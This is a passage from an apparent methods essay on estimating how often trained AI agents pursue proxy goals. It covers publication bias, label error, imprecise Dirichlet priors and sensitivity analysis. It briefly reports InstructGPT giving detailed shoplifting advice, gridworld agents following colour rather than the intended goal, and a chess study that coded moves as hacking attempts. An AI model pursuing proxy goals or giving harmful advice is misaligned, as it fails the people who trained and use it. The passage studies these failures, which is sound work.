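*Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48% of negative ones, so r is about 2.

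Comparing preregistered papers with others gives an indirect estimate of r, because researchers who have announced their plans find it harder to hide a negative result. *Preregistration in practice* cites one comparison in which 64% of preregistered psychology papers and 79% of the others had positive results, and another in which the figures were 48% and 66%. Dividing the odds of a positive result in the other papers by the odds in the preregistered ones gives an r of about 2.1 in both comparisons. The difference is far greater for Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports positive results in 44% of 71 Registered Reports and 96% of 152 standard papers, so r would be about 31. All three calculations assume that both groups of papers test equally plausible hypotheses, which may not be true.

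| Evidence | r | Six in eight becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 63 large meta-analyses | 1.2 | 71% |
| Antidepressant trials | 2.0 | 60% |
| Preregistered and other psychology papers | 2.1 | 59% |
| Minimum-wage studies | 3 | 50% |
| Developmental psychology | 4.7 | 39% |
| Registered Reports and standard papers | 31 | 9% |

Mathur and VanderWeele suggest that their overall figure is low because large meta-analyses include results that weren't a paper's main finding. By the same reasoning, a case table that includes every qualifying arm should have a lower r than one compiled from abstracts. But the eight setups come from papers written to show a failure, so 1.2 looks too low for them. Any r from about 2 to 10 is defensible, and raising r alone from 2 to 10 lowers the share from 60% to 23%.

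#### Measuring r for trained agents

One way to narrow the range is to find a sweep, a set of experiments with every outcome reported. Dividing the documented odds by the odds in a comparable sweep gives r. For example, if 40% of the setups in a sweep were proxy cases, r would be 3 / (0.4/0.6), or 4.5. Brown and Young, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek, have run sweeps, but the share of proxy cases can't be calculated from them because the intended goal could be either colour or shape. Similar sweeps with a stated goal would be very useful.

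Another way is to rerun the documented experiments. Andrews and Kasy show that, without selection, an original result and its replication are interchangeable, so any asymmetry between them reveals how publication favoured one result over another. For yes-or-no outcomes, this leads to a simple estimate. Suppose a team retrains one agent in each documented setup with a new seed. A setup with proxy rate θ gives a proxy followed by an intended outcome with probability θ(1 − θ), and the reverse order has the same probability. Selection makes the first order r times as common in the record, so

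r ≈ (proxy cases that rerun as intended) / (intended cases that rerun as proxy)

If 12 documented proxy cases and four intended ones changed on the rerun, r would be about 3. The eight setups would produce very few such changes, and none if every seed of a setup behaves alike. The estimate also assumes that researchers selected on the outcome of one run. If a team tries several seeds and publishes only setups that fail reliably, it is selecting on θ itself, and reruns would miss much of the selection.

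### Bounds that need no model

An analyst who distrusts every value of r can instead ask how many further qualifying experiments, M, researchers ran but did not report. The overall share of proxy cases would be 6 / (8 + M) if all M agents pursued the intended goal, and (6 + M) / (8 + M) if all M pursued a proxy.

| Unreported cases (M) | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
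| 4 | 50% | 83% |
| 8 | 38% | 88% |
| 18 | 23% | 92% |
| 100 | 6% | 98% |

The lowest shares for M = 4 and M = 18 match the corrections for r = 3 and r = 10, because in both cases researchers document every proxy case and leave out only intended ones. The bounds are certain once M is known, but they cover only the experiments that people ran, so applying them to a new setup adds further uncertainty.

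These bounds widen quickly because they allow the missing cases to be as extreme as possible. Statisticians can get tighter ones by assuming more. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, start from an existing bound on the error that M missing studies could cause in an average. It assumes that results are normally distributed and that more precise studies are at least as likely to be published as less precise ones. If N published results all have standard deviation σ, the error is at most

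σ × φ(z) / p, where p = N / (N + M)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and z is the point with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. With eight published results and eight missing ones, the limit is 0.8σ. If σ is 1 in log-odds and the published average is 75%, the true average could be as low as 57%, compared with 38% by counting. Hu and colleagues show that the assumption about precision can fail when publication depends on statistical significance, and they compute bounds for a broader class of models.

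### Selection models for sparse data

A selection model describes how the probability of publication depends on a study's result. In principle, an analyst can then estimate the average effect and the strength of selection together. Mathur warns that this can require many studies, especially for more complex forms of selection.

Li and colleagues describe a comparison of 15 psychology topics that each had both a meta-analysis and a large replication across several laboratories. On average, the meta-analyses gave effects almost three times as large as the replications did, and three standard corrections for publication bias didn't meaningfully reduce the difference. Li and colleagues think one reason may be that each correction had to infer the severity of publication bias from the same, often small, set of studies it was correcting. They prefer to assume a severity, informed by evidence from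 many other meta-analyses.

An example from Li and colleagues shows the limits of correcting for selection. A meta-analysis found that about two thirds of infants preferred a helpful character to an unhelpful one, but a replication by 37 laboratories found that 49% did. Correcting for selection generally improved Li and colleagues' forecasts, but for this replication all of their prediction intervals contained the laboratories' results less often than they should have. Unmeasured differences between the old and new studies probably account for much of the remaining error.

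Proxy rates from a few agents per setup are what statisticians call sparse data, because some counts will be zero or close to it. Two kinds of selection model exist for such data:

| Model | What makes publication likelier | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|
| t-statistic | A result that is large relative to its standard error | Counts for each study, and an assumed share of studies published |
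| Copas–Heckman | Greater precision, and a hidden score that can be correlated with the result | Counts for each study, and assumed values for what the data can't determine |

Hu, Zhou and Hattori (2024), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta-analysis of sparse data*, developed the t-statistic version and applied it to 18 trials of catheters treated to prevent bloodstream infections. In several trials, no patient with a treated catheter became infected. If no trials are missing, the treated catheters cut the odds of infection by 74%. If 30% of trials are missing (about eight), the reduction is 58% and the confidence interval includes a reduction of zero. An older method, which replaces the counts with a normal approximation, gives only 62% even with no trials missing, so the choice of approximation changed the estimate nearly as much as eight missing trials did.

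For proxy rates, the t-statistic would be a setup's log-odds divided by its standard error. If eight of ten agents pursue the proxy, the log-odds are 1.39, the standard error is 0.79 and the t-statistic is 1.75. As with the prediction intervals, one agent per setup isn't enough, so the model can't use the eight codes. Even with counts from several agents per setup, the method estimates the between-case spread poorly, and its estimates of the average are still slightly off when there are few studies and the spread is large.

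*Copas-Heckman-type sensitivity analysis for publication bias in rare-event meta-analysis* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Copas-Heckman model to sparse data. The model suits a literature in which large studies get published whatever they find. It doesn't fit demonstrations of goal misgeneralization well, because one clear failure was enough for a paper. If researchers start reporting ten or more seeds per setup, the t-statistic model would be the more natural choice. Until then, an assumed value of r makes the same correction with fewer assumptions.

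Mathur also offers a worst-case check, which drops every result of the kind that is more likely to be published and averages the rest. This is often informative in medicine, because a trial without a significant result still reports an estimated effect. With yes-or-no codes, the check leaves only the cases where the agent pursued its intended goal, so the estimated proxy rate is always zero.

### When the label itself is in doubt

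All of these corrections assume that the codes are correct, which can be a mistake. For example, OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice.

Shah and colleagues give two explanations. The first is goal misgeneralization. Training may have included few harmful questions, so a model that always gives an informative answer would have done as well as one that refuses when it should. The second is a flawed specification. Raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful answers too, in which case the model learned what its training taught. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that some raters preferred the harmful answer and others did not.

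Shah's team later suggested asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the model is a case of goal misgeneralization. Nobody recorded the answer, and the team expects such questions to get harder as systems become more complicated.

If the specification was flawed, InstructGPT drops out of the table rather than becoming an intended case, because training rewarded the behaviour. Laplace's rule gives 73% with it and 70% without it, so the dispute hardly affects the overall estimate. It would matter a lot for an estimate based only on language models, since InstructGPT is the only one in the table.

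Coders can also confuse one code with the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed. When they offered a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem. When they made the line green, many agents chose it. If the designers had wanted lines, a coder who saw only the second test would have labelled many of these agents "intended". Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that those agents were still following colour, through the image's green channel.

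Studies can also mislabel ordinary mistakes as misbehaviour. Summerfield and colleagues criticise a study of language models playing chess that counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent. Those moves might also have been poor play.

### Correcting for label error

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let a be the probability that a coder labels a true proxy case "proxy", and b the probability that the coder labels a true intended case "intended". The recorded share, u, then mixes correct labels with false ones. In the notation used here, the relationship in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) is

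u = ta + (1 − t)(1 − b)

and solving for the true share gives

t = (u + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

If the recorded share is 75% and accuracy is 90% on both labels, the true share is 0.65/0.8, or 81%. The correction raises the share because random errors pull any recorded share towards one half. With 70% accuracy, the formula gives 0.45/0.4, or 113%, which is impossible.

The formula gives an impossible answer because it treats the recorded share as exact and ignores chance. If every agent pursued a proxy, coders with 70% accuracy would label only 70% of cases "proxy" in the long run, but in a sample of eight they would label six or more that way 55% of the time. Six in eight is therefore consistent with 70% accuracy.

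A Bayesian calculation avoids this. For each true share from 0 to 100%, it computes the recorded share u that would result, then weights that true share by the likelihood of the record, u⁶(1 − u)². The table compares the two methods, with a uniform prior on the true share and no correction for selection.

| Accuracy on both labels | Formula | Bayesian estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
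| 100% | 75% | 70% | 40 to 93% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 37 to 98% |
| 80% | 92% | 74% | 30 to 99% |
| 70% | 113% | 70% | 18 to 99% |

Label error barely changes the estimate but makes the interval much wider. Even a small error rate may have a large effect if the analyst uses a set of priors instead of a single one.

In practice, a and b are unknown too. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes how to estimate them and the true share together, using data from subjects whose condition is known. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) did this for a COVID-19 survey in Santa Clara County, California, where 1.5% of people tested positive and the test's false-positive rate was about 0.5%. The posterior had a second peak at zero because false positives could have accounted for much of the result.

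To check coders in the same way, a team needs agents whose goals it already knows. It could train some agents on the proxy reward and others only on levels that separate the two goals, then have coders label them without knowing which is which. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have trained agents only on separating levels, but none on the proxy goal.

When both corrections apply, the analyst should correct for selection first. Researchers write a paper because they believe the agent pursued a proxy, so selection acts on the recorded label. With r = 3 and 90% label accuracy, correcting for selection lowers the recorded share of proxy cases from 75% to 50%, and correcting for label error then leaves it at 50%. The reverse order gives 59%.

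## Testing how far the answer depends on the assumptions

The estimate for the eight setups has already taken several values, including 70% under Laplace's rule, 60% if the 25-step Monster Gridworld agents count as intended, and 47% with a selection ratio of 3. A sensitivity analysis makes such changes in an orderly way, to find out which assumptions matter most. It has four steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the estimate. Next to each, write the value used and the other values that someone could reasonably defend. Do this before calculating any results.
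2. Change one assumption at a time and leave the rest alone.
3. Change several together, except where the changes contradict each other.
4. Report which assumption moves the answer most, and any value at which a decision would change.

The table shows the second step for the running example. The baseline of 70% comes from applying Laplace's rule to eight cases, six of them proxy cases, and assumes equal weights, perfect labels and no selection.

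| Assumption | Alternative | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Jeffreys | 72% |
| | Start from 20%, two imaginary cases in total | 64% |
| | Start from 80%, two imaginary cases in total | 76% |
| Cases included | Any one proxy case dropped | 67% |
| | Either intended case dropped | 78% |
| Labels | 25-step Monster Gridworld coded "intended" | 60% |
| | 90% accuracy on both labels | 73% |
| Unit | One case per environment, "proxy" if any version failed | 88% |
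| | Monster Gridworld agents counted singly | 58% |
| Weight | Each case counts as a half | 67% |
| | Each case counts as a quarter | 63% |
| Selection ratio | 2 | 56% |
| | 3 | 47% |
| | 10 | 23% |

The estimate depends most on the selection ratio. Any ratio from 2 to 10 is defensible, and raising it from 2 to 10 lowers the estimate from 56% to 23%. The choice of what to count as one case has the next largest effect, although counting each Monster Gridworld agent separately is hard to defend. Dropping an intended case changes the estimate more than dropping a proxy case because there are only two intended cases.

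This ranking depends partly on how wide a range the analyst tries for each assumption. If a sweep of experiments showed that the selection ratio was between 2 and 3, varying it within that range would move the estimate by only nine points, less than changing the unit does. The ranking also depends on which quantity the analyst is estimating. Halving or doubling the scale of the prior for τ doesn't change the 70%, but it greatly changes the range for a new setup's own rate.

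### Changing several assumptions together

The next table combines the selection ratio, r, with two doubtful decisions about Monster Gridworld.

| Record | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five in eight (25-step version coded "intended") | 60% | 44% | 36% | 15% |
| Six in eight | 70% | 56% | 47% | 23% |
| Six in seven (100-step version dropped) | 78% | 65% | 57% | 32% |

With r between 2 and 10, the estimates now run from 15% to 65%. Changing only one assumption at a time would miss both ends of that range.

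Some combinations of assumptions make no sense. If an analyst counts only the six headline arms and sets r to 10, the estimate falls from 88% to 51%. This record has no intended cases for the correction to adjust, so the whole reduction comes from the one imaginary intended case in Laplace's prior.

An evaluator can also check which changes to the assumptions would reverse a decision. Suppose the evaluator will pay for an expensive separating test only if the estimated probability of a proxy is above 50%. The estimate drops below 50% once r exceeds about 2.6, so the decision depends on r, which nobody has measured. Recoding two of the proxy cases as intended would bring the estimate to exactly 50%. If the prior is worth only two imaginary cases, changing it alone can't reverse the decision, because the estimate can't fall below 60%.

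### Using every prior in a family

That 60% is the lowest result from a whole family of priors. The analyst calculates the result for every prior in the family and reports the lowest and highest. Trying only three or four priors leaves open whether a fifth would have changed the answer more.

Walley (1996), in *Inferences from multinomial data*, introduced the imprecise Dirichlet model for problems in which there is no prior information. A Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The analyst fixes the total number of pseudocounts, which Walley calls s, but allows every way of dividing them among the outcomes. (In the formula for Laplace's rule, s was the number of proxy cases.) If n of N cases had a certain outcome and a prior gives that outcome a share t of the pseudocounts, the probability that the next case has it is (n + st) / (N + s). Letting t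 range from 0 to 1 gives

lower probability = n / (N + s)

upper probability = (n + s) / (N + s)

Walley's example is a bag of marbles whose colours are unknown. Six draws produce blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With s = 2, the probability that the next marble is red lies between 0.125 and 0.375, as Lee calculates in a worked example for the software package *imprecise101*. With s = 1 the range is 0.143 to 0.286, and with s = 0 it narrows to the share of red among the six draws, 0.167. Before the first draw, the range is 0 to 1 for any positive s.

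For the eight setups, the probability that the next agent pursues a proxy is 60 to 80% with s = 2 and 67 to 78% with s = 1. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains the two ends of each range as the raw share after adding s observations that all have the same outcome. With s = 2, the proxy share would be six in ten if two further agents both pursued the intended goal, and eight in ten if both pursued a proxy. The same bounds would apply if two experiments had gone unreported.

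Earlier, listing nine kinds of proxy instead of one lowered the probability of the intended goal from 30% to 17%. This model avoids that problem because the probability stays at 20 to 40% however finely the analyst divides the proxies. Walley wanted this property because a person who doesn't know which outcomes are possible can't make a definitive list of them.

The choice of s is a judgement. Bernard interprets it as the number of observations needed to halve the gap between the lower and upper probabilities, which starts at 100 percentage points. As s approaches zero, the model reduces to the raw share and becomes overconfident. As s grows without limit, the set expands to include every possible prior, and the analyst learns nothing from the observations. Bernard suggests 1 or 2 but doesn't consider the matter settled. With two outcomes, s = 1 is enough to include the Jeffreys prior, while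 Laplace's uniform prior requires s = 2.

In *Learning from multinomial data*, Coolen and Augustin offer an alternative that also gives lower and upper probabilities. It is nonparametric, so it needs no Dirichlet priors, and it makes no assumption about the number of categories.

### Why this is not a credible interval

The 40–93% credible interval comes from a single prior. Given that prior, the interval has a 95% probability of containing the unknown proxy rate, and some rates inside it are more likely than others. The 60–80% range comes from a set of priors, each of which gives one probability that the next agent will pursue a proxy. This range doesn't come with a probability of being right, and there is no reason to favour its middle over its ends. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) likewise treats lower and upper probabilities, at their simplest, as bounds on a collection of ordinary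 probabilities.

Each prior in the set also has its own credible interval for the proxy rate. The 95% interval runs from 30 to 86% at the lower end of the set and from 52 to 97% at the upper end. Allowing for both the choice of prior and the small number of cases gives a range of 30 to 97%.

Bernard interprets the two probabilities as betting rates. If a ticket pays $1 when the next agent pursues a proxy, a person with a range of 60 to 80% would buy it for up to 60 cents, sell it for 80 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between. A person with a single probability of 70% would buy it at any price below 70 cents and sell it at any price above that.

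The width of the range is s / (N + s), so it depends on the number of cases, not their outcomes. Four proxy cases in eight give a range of 40 to 60%, and eight in eight give 80 to 100%. Sixty in 80 would give 73 to 76%, but this range accounts only for the choice of prior, not for how the cases were selected.

To allow for selection too, an analyst can vary r along with the prior. With s = 2 and r = 3, the eight setups give a range of 36 to 60%. If r can be anything from 2 to 10, the range widens to 15 to 68%.

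### Rare outcomes and informative sets

Setting s to 2 can make estimates change too quickly when an outcome hasn't occurred yet. *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) gives an example of a system with four parts that back each other up, where one cause may disable several at once. An analyst believes that at most 1.5% of failures will involve exactly three parts. Of the 36 failures on record, 35 involved one part and one involved two. With s = 2, the upper probability that the next failure involves three parts drops from 1.5% to below 0.1%, a factor of 19, even though 36 failures are not much evidence against something expected at most once in 67.

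Troffaes and colleagues respond with an informative set of priors, which has limits on both the starting probability and s. If the starting probability lies between t₁ and t₂ and s lies between s₁ and s₂, then

lower probability = the smaller of (n + s₁t₁) / (N + s₁) and (n + s₂t₁) / (N + s₂)

upper probability = the larger of (n + s₁t₂) / (N + s₁) and (n + s₂t₂) / (N + s₂)

With s between 1 and 10, the upper probability of a three-part failure falls only to 0.33%.

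To choose the limits on s, they suggest imagining data. For proxy goals, an evaluator could imagine testing a series of agents that all pursue the intended goal. The larger limit is the number of such agents it would take to halve the upper probability of a proxy, and the smaller limit is the number it would take to halve the lower probability. Someone who would halve the lower probability after one agent and the upper one after ten should use limits of 1 and 10.

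Using an interval for s also widens the range when the data contradict the prior. Suppose an evaluator expected a proxy rate between 20 and 50% before seeing the eight setups, in which 75% are proxy cases. With s fixed at 2, the new range is 64 to 70%, which is very narrow even though the data contradict the prior. With s between 1 and 10, it is 44 to 72%, almost as wide as the original. If the evaluator had expected 60 to 90%, which includes the observed rate, the same interval for s would give a narrower range of 67 to 83%.

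### When the observations may be wrong

The imprecise Dirichlet model is meant for someone who starts with no opinion. Walley showed that a set containing every prior, which represents complete ignorance, leaves all probabilities at 0 to 100% whatever the data. He therefore used near-ignorance, which means having no opinion about the next case but some opinion about other things. With s = 2, for example, the probability that the next two agents pursue a proxy and the intended goal, in that order, starts at no more than 1/6, compared with a maximum of 1/4 under complete ignorance.

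Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, found that this remedy fails if observations can be wrong. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, extended the result to near-ignorant sets in general. Their theorem has four conditions, given here in terms of proxy goals:

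- Each agent has a true goal that nobody observes directly. The goals are independent draws with the same unknown proxy rate.
- The analyst sees only a code for each agent. The code depends on the agent's true goal and not otherwise on the proxy rate, and the analyst knows how often coders make each kind of error.
- The probability of getting the recorded codes is above zero for every possible proxy rate, including 0 and 100%, and it changes smoothly with the rate.
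- The set of priors is near-ignorant, so the probability that the next agent pursues a proxy starts at 0 to 100%.

If all four conditions hold, the probability could still be anywhere from 0 to 100% after any number of cases. The third condition holds whenever coders can mislabel cases in both directions, however rarely. It fails when the labels are perfect and there is at least one case of each kind, because one proxy case rules out a proxy rate of 0% and one intended case rules out a proxy rate of 100%.

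The extreme priors in the set cause this. An analyst who is almost certain that agents never pursue proxies will dismiss each "proxy" code as a coding error. The table shows the estimate under different starting probabilities when six of eight codes are "proxy" and s = 2.

| Starting probability of a proxy | Estimate with perfect labels | Estimate with 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 99% |
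| 90% | 78% | 91% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% |
| 10% | 62% | 61% |
| 1% | 60% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.001% | 60% | 3% |

With ten times as many cases in the same proportions and 90% accuracy, even a tiny starting probability would give an estimate of about 78%, unless it was as low as about 10⁻⁴⁰. The set also includes starting probabilities that low, so the lower probability would still be zero.

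Piatti and colleagues considered several ways around the problem. Replacing the known error rate with a distribution over possible rates doesn't help, and predicting the next code instead of the next goal doesn't either. With 90% accuracy, the proportion of "proxy" codes must lie between 10% and 90%, and the predicted probability that the next code will be "proxy" stays at exactly that range.

A third idea is to apply the imprecise Dirichlet model to the codes as if they were perfect, then correct the result for label error. This method ignores the error rate in the first step and uses it in the second. It gives a sensible-looking range for the eight setups, 63 to 88%, but it can produce negative probabilities in other cases, such as when an outcome never appears in ten observations and the error rate is 20%.

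#### What the theorem means for goals

People infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Running more test episodes makes a coding error less likely, but an agent that misses the coin a thousand times could still have a flaw in its perception that only looks like a proxy goal. The theorem therefore applies to anyone trying to learn true goals from near-ignorance, even with thousands of documented cases.

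An evaluator can avoid the risk of miscoding an agent's goal by predicting something observable, namely whether a coder who follows the written rules will record "proxy" for the next agent's first separating test. The code is then the outcome itself, so it can't misstate the outcome, and the range of 60 to 80% stands. This approach is close to Shah and colleagues' definition of a goal, which refers only to behaviour. It is less useful to a developer who wants to know how an agent will act in situations unlike the test, since that depends on what causes the behaviour.

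The other way is to leave out the extreme priors. With 90% label accuracy, priors between 10 and 90% give a range of 61 to 91%, and those between 1 and 99% give 57 to 99%. Piatti and colleagues report that learning becomes possible once nearly certain priors are excluded, but they see no principled cutoff. The lack of one seems acceptable, since few evaluators would insist on a prior of one in 100,000 that an agent pursues a proxy, and those who do should have to defend it. But an analyst who excludes such priors no longer starts from near-ignorance.

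### Measuring sensitivity without refitting the model

Anyone can recalculate Laplace's rule in seconds, but a large hierarchical model can take hours to fit, so trying many priors is slow. Statisticians have therefore developed tools that estimate the effect of a different prior from a single fit.

*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that raises either the prior or the likelihood to a power close to 1 and checks how much the posterior changes. The method uses importance sampling to reweight the existing posterior samples, which avoids refitting the model. The pattern of changes can reveal a conflict between the prior and the data. *priorsense* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2026) describes an R package that implements the method.

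For proxy goals, raising the likelihood to a power is the same as giving each case a fractional weight, as a power prior does. Raising the prior to a power can miss sensitivity to the prior. Laplace's uniform prior stays flat when raised to any power, so the check would find no sensitivity, even though a different starting probability can move the estimate to 64% or 76%. Kallioinen and colleagues warn that such a result means only that the check found no sensitivity to this kind of change.

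Sugasawa (2024), in *Prior Sensitivity Analysis without Model Re-fit*, compares the original posterior with the one that a specific alternative prior would produce. One of the measures is the Hellinger distance, H, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If w is the alternative prior divided by the original one, then

H² = 1 − E[√w] / √E[w]

where E is an average over samples from the original posterior. For the eight setups, replacing the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior gives a distance of 0.07. A prior that starts from 20% with two imaginary cases gives 0.15. One with a single imaginary proxy case and nine imaginary intended ones, which lowers the estimate to 39%, gives 0.72. Sugasawa recommends using the wider prior as the original, because the calculation can become unstable if the alternative is wider.

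The result also depends on which parameters the analyst puts priors on. Sugasawa fitted a hierarchical beta model to tumour counts from 71 groups of rats. Changing the priors hardly affected the estimates when they were on the average rate and the spread, but similar changes had a large effect when they were on the two parameters of the beta distribution, because the data contain little information about those parameters separately. A hierarchical model of proxy rates should therefore have its priors on the average rate and the spread, which are also easier to think about.

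### What sensitivity can't show

With only eight cases, any honest analysis will be sensitive to some of its assumptions, and a prior isn't wrong just because a different one would change the answer. Röver and colleagues point out that there need not be a single correct prior, since different priors are different preconditions for the analysis. Two analysts with different background knowledge can therefore reach different conclusions from the same cases without either making a mistake.

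The analyst also shouldn't switch to whichever prior makes the answer most stable. With a prior worth a thousand imaginary cases, the estimate would barely change if the analyst dropped a case or recoded Monster Gridworld, but only because the real cases would carry almost no weight. Reasons for choosing a prior have to come from outside the sensitivity analysis, for example from what researchers know about the training method.

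Sensitivity analysis is a better guide to what to investigate next. For the eight setups, choosing between the Laplace and Jeffreys priors could change the estimate by two percentage points, while running a sweep of experiments and reporting every outcome could change it by 30 or more, because it would measure the selection ratio.

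## How wide the stated uncertainty should be and what the width changes

Anyone who publishes a prior has to allow for all its doubtful assumptions at once. In the table for the running example, each row adds one source of uncertainty to those in the rows above it.

| Source added | Probability that the next agent pursues a proxy | 95% range for the average rate | 95% range for the new setup's own rate |
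|---|---|---|---|
| Few cases: six in eight, uniform prior | 70% | 40 to 93% | 40 to 93% |
| Spread between setups: half-normal (2.0) prior for τ | 70% | 40 to 93% | 5% to over 99% |
| Distance from the new agent: each case counts as a half | 67% | 28 to 95% | 3% to over 99% |
| Selection: r anywhere from 2 to 10 | 38 to 58% | 7 to 92% | Under 1% to over 99% |
| Labels: 90% accuracy | 37 to 58% | 2 to 96% | Under 1% to over 99% |

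The last two rows apply the uniform prior to the true average rate, and their ranges cover every selection ratio r from 2 to 10. At r = 4, near the middle of that span, the last row's estimate is 48%, with a credible interval of 6 to 94% for the average rate.

The range for the average rate widens from 53 percentage points to 94, and selection adds the most width. For the new setup's rate, the variation between cases is enough by itself to make the range cover nearly the whole scale.

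The estimate for r = 10 is higher here than the 23% in the sensitivity analysis, partly because half-weighted cases move it less from its starting point of 50%. The estimate now depends heavily on that starting point. For r = 4, an evaluator who starts from 20%, with two imaginary cases in total, gets about 28% instead of 48%.

More cases of the same kind would shrink only the first source. With 60 proxy cases in 80, the first row's range would narrow to 64–83%. The other sources need different remedies:

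- The spread between setups remains however many cases there are, but testing agents from the new setup would locate that setup within it.
- Distance shrinks only if the new cases resemble the agent more closely. A fixed half weight hides this, because it treats 8,000 small game agents as 4,000 relevant ones. Anyone with that many cases should cap their total weight.
- Selection between r = 2 and r = 10 would leave the average rate anywhere from 23 to 60%, even with endless cases in the same proportions.
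- Labels with an accuracy somewhere between 80 and 100% would leave it between 75 and 92%, even without selection.

### What the width changes

If an agent will take only one separating test and nothing else depends on its goal, the width of the stated uncertainty doesn't matter. An evaluator who knows that the proxy rate is 70% should make the same bets on that test as one who is very unsure of the rate but whose average estimate is 70%.

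Distributions with the same mean give different predictions once a second result is involved. Suppose several agents share one unknown proxy rate, as different seeds of a single setup do. The table compares a known rate with two beta distributions with the same mean. Beta(7, 3) has ten pseudocounts and Beta(0.7, 0.3) has one.

| Belief about the shared rate | Next agent pursues a proxy | The same, after one intended outcome | After five intended outcomes | Five new agents all pursue a proxy | None of the five does |
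|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Beta(7, 3) | 70% | 64% | 47% | 23% | 1% |
| Beta(0.7, 0.3) | 70% | 35% | 12% | 47% | 11% |

After five intended outcomes, the estimate is 7/15 under the narrower distribution and 0.7/6 under the wider one. The chance that five new agents all pursue a proxy comes from applying the counting rule after each result. For the wider distribution it is

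0.7 × 1.7/2 × 2.7/3 × 3.7/4 × 4.7/5 = 0.47

because every proxy outcome makes the next one more likely. In all three rows, the expected number of proxy-pursuing agents is 3.5 out of five.

Whether the chance that all five agents fail is 17% or 47% matters to a developer who plans to use five so that some will behave as intended. The 17% comes from multiplying together five 70% chances of failure, which understates the risk of a shared failure unless the 70% rate is known exactly.

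Width also determines whether another test is worth paying for. Suppose a developer will deploy only if the estimated probability of a proxy is below 50%. Under Beta(0.7, 0.3), one agent that pursues the intended goal is enough to bring the estimate below that threshold. Under Beta(7, 3), it takes five, so if the developer can afford to test only one more agent, the result can't change the decision.

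For the full budget above, with r = 4, one intended outcome from the new setup lowers the estimate for its next agent from 48% to roughly 28%, while one proxy outcome raises it to about 70%.

### One number or a range

Philosophers disagree about whether thin evidence calls for a single probability with a wide distribution behind it, or for no single probability at all.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example that makes a range of probabilities attractive. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object is toothpaste seems arbitrary, and a faster computer wouldn't help, because the evidence is too unspecific. Giving a range, such as 10 to 80%, seems more honest.

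Another argument for stating a range is that it can show how much evidence supports an estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin known to be fair, which has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, with a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. A forecaster who gives single probabilities would say 50% for heads on either coin, while one who gives ranges can say exactly 50% for the first and 0 to 100% for the second.

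Defenders of precise probabilities reply that the difference lies in resilience, or how little an estimate moves when new evidence arrives. One more toss hardly changes the estimate for the familiar coin but changes the estimate for the unfamiliar one a lot. The two beta distributions differ in this way. The reply works for prediction, but it doesn't justify many people's preference for betting on the familiar coin.

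The width of a range doesn't reliably measure the amount of evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other about a coin's bias, the range may be wide even though there is plenty of evidence.

#### The two bets

Elga's main objection to using a range of probabilities is that it can permit you to refuse a sure gain. Suppose someone offers you two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 otherwise, while bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 otherwise. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both makes no sense. A person with a single probability never refuses both, because A is attractive below 60% and B above 40%. For a person with a range of 10 to 80%, each bet looks good at one end and bad at the other, so many decision rules permit refusing A and then B.

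The running example's range of 37 to 58% has the same problem if the winning amount is $11 instead of $15. Bet A is then worth taking below about 52% and bet B above about 48%, and both thresholds fall inside the range.

One response is to bet according to the middle of the range. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of giving a range. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to justify a price of exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens.

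Chandler defends ranges against this argument in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chandler and others identified a decision rule for ranges that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Other defenders of ranges think refusing both can be legitimate, and point out that the stricter rule has odd consequences elsewhere. The bets therefore don't refute ranges, but anyone who reports a range needs to give a decision rule with it.

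#### Ranges that widen with evidence

The other well-known difficulty is dilation, in which learning something makes a range wider. Suppose an evaluator puts the probability that an agent is pursuing a proxy at exactly 50%, then runs a new detection tool whose accuracy is completely unknown but is the same whichever goal the agent has. The probability of a proxy then equals the tool's accuracy if the result is "proxy", and one minus the accuracy if the result is "intended". Because the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%, either result widens the evaluator's estimate from exactly 50% to that whole range.

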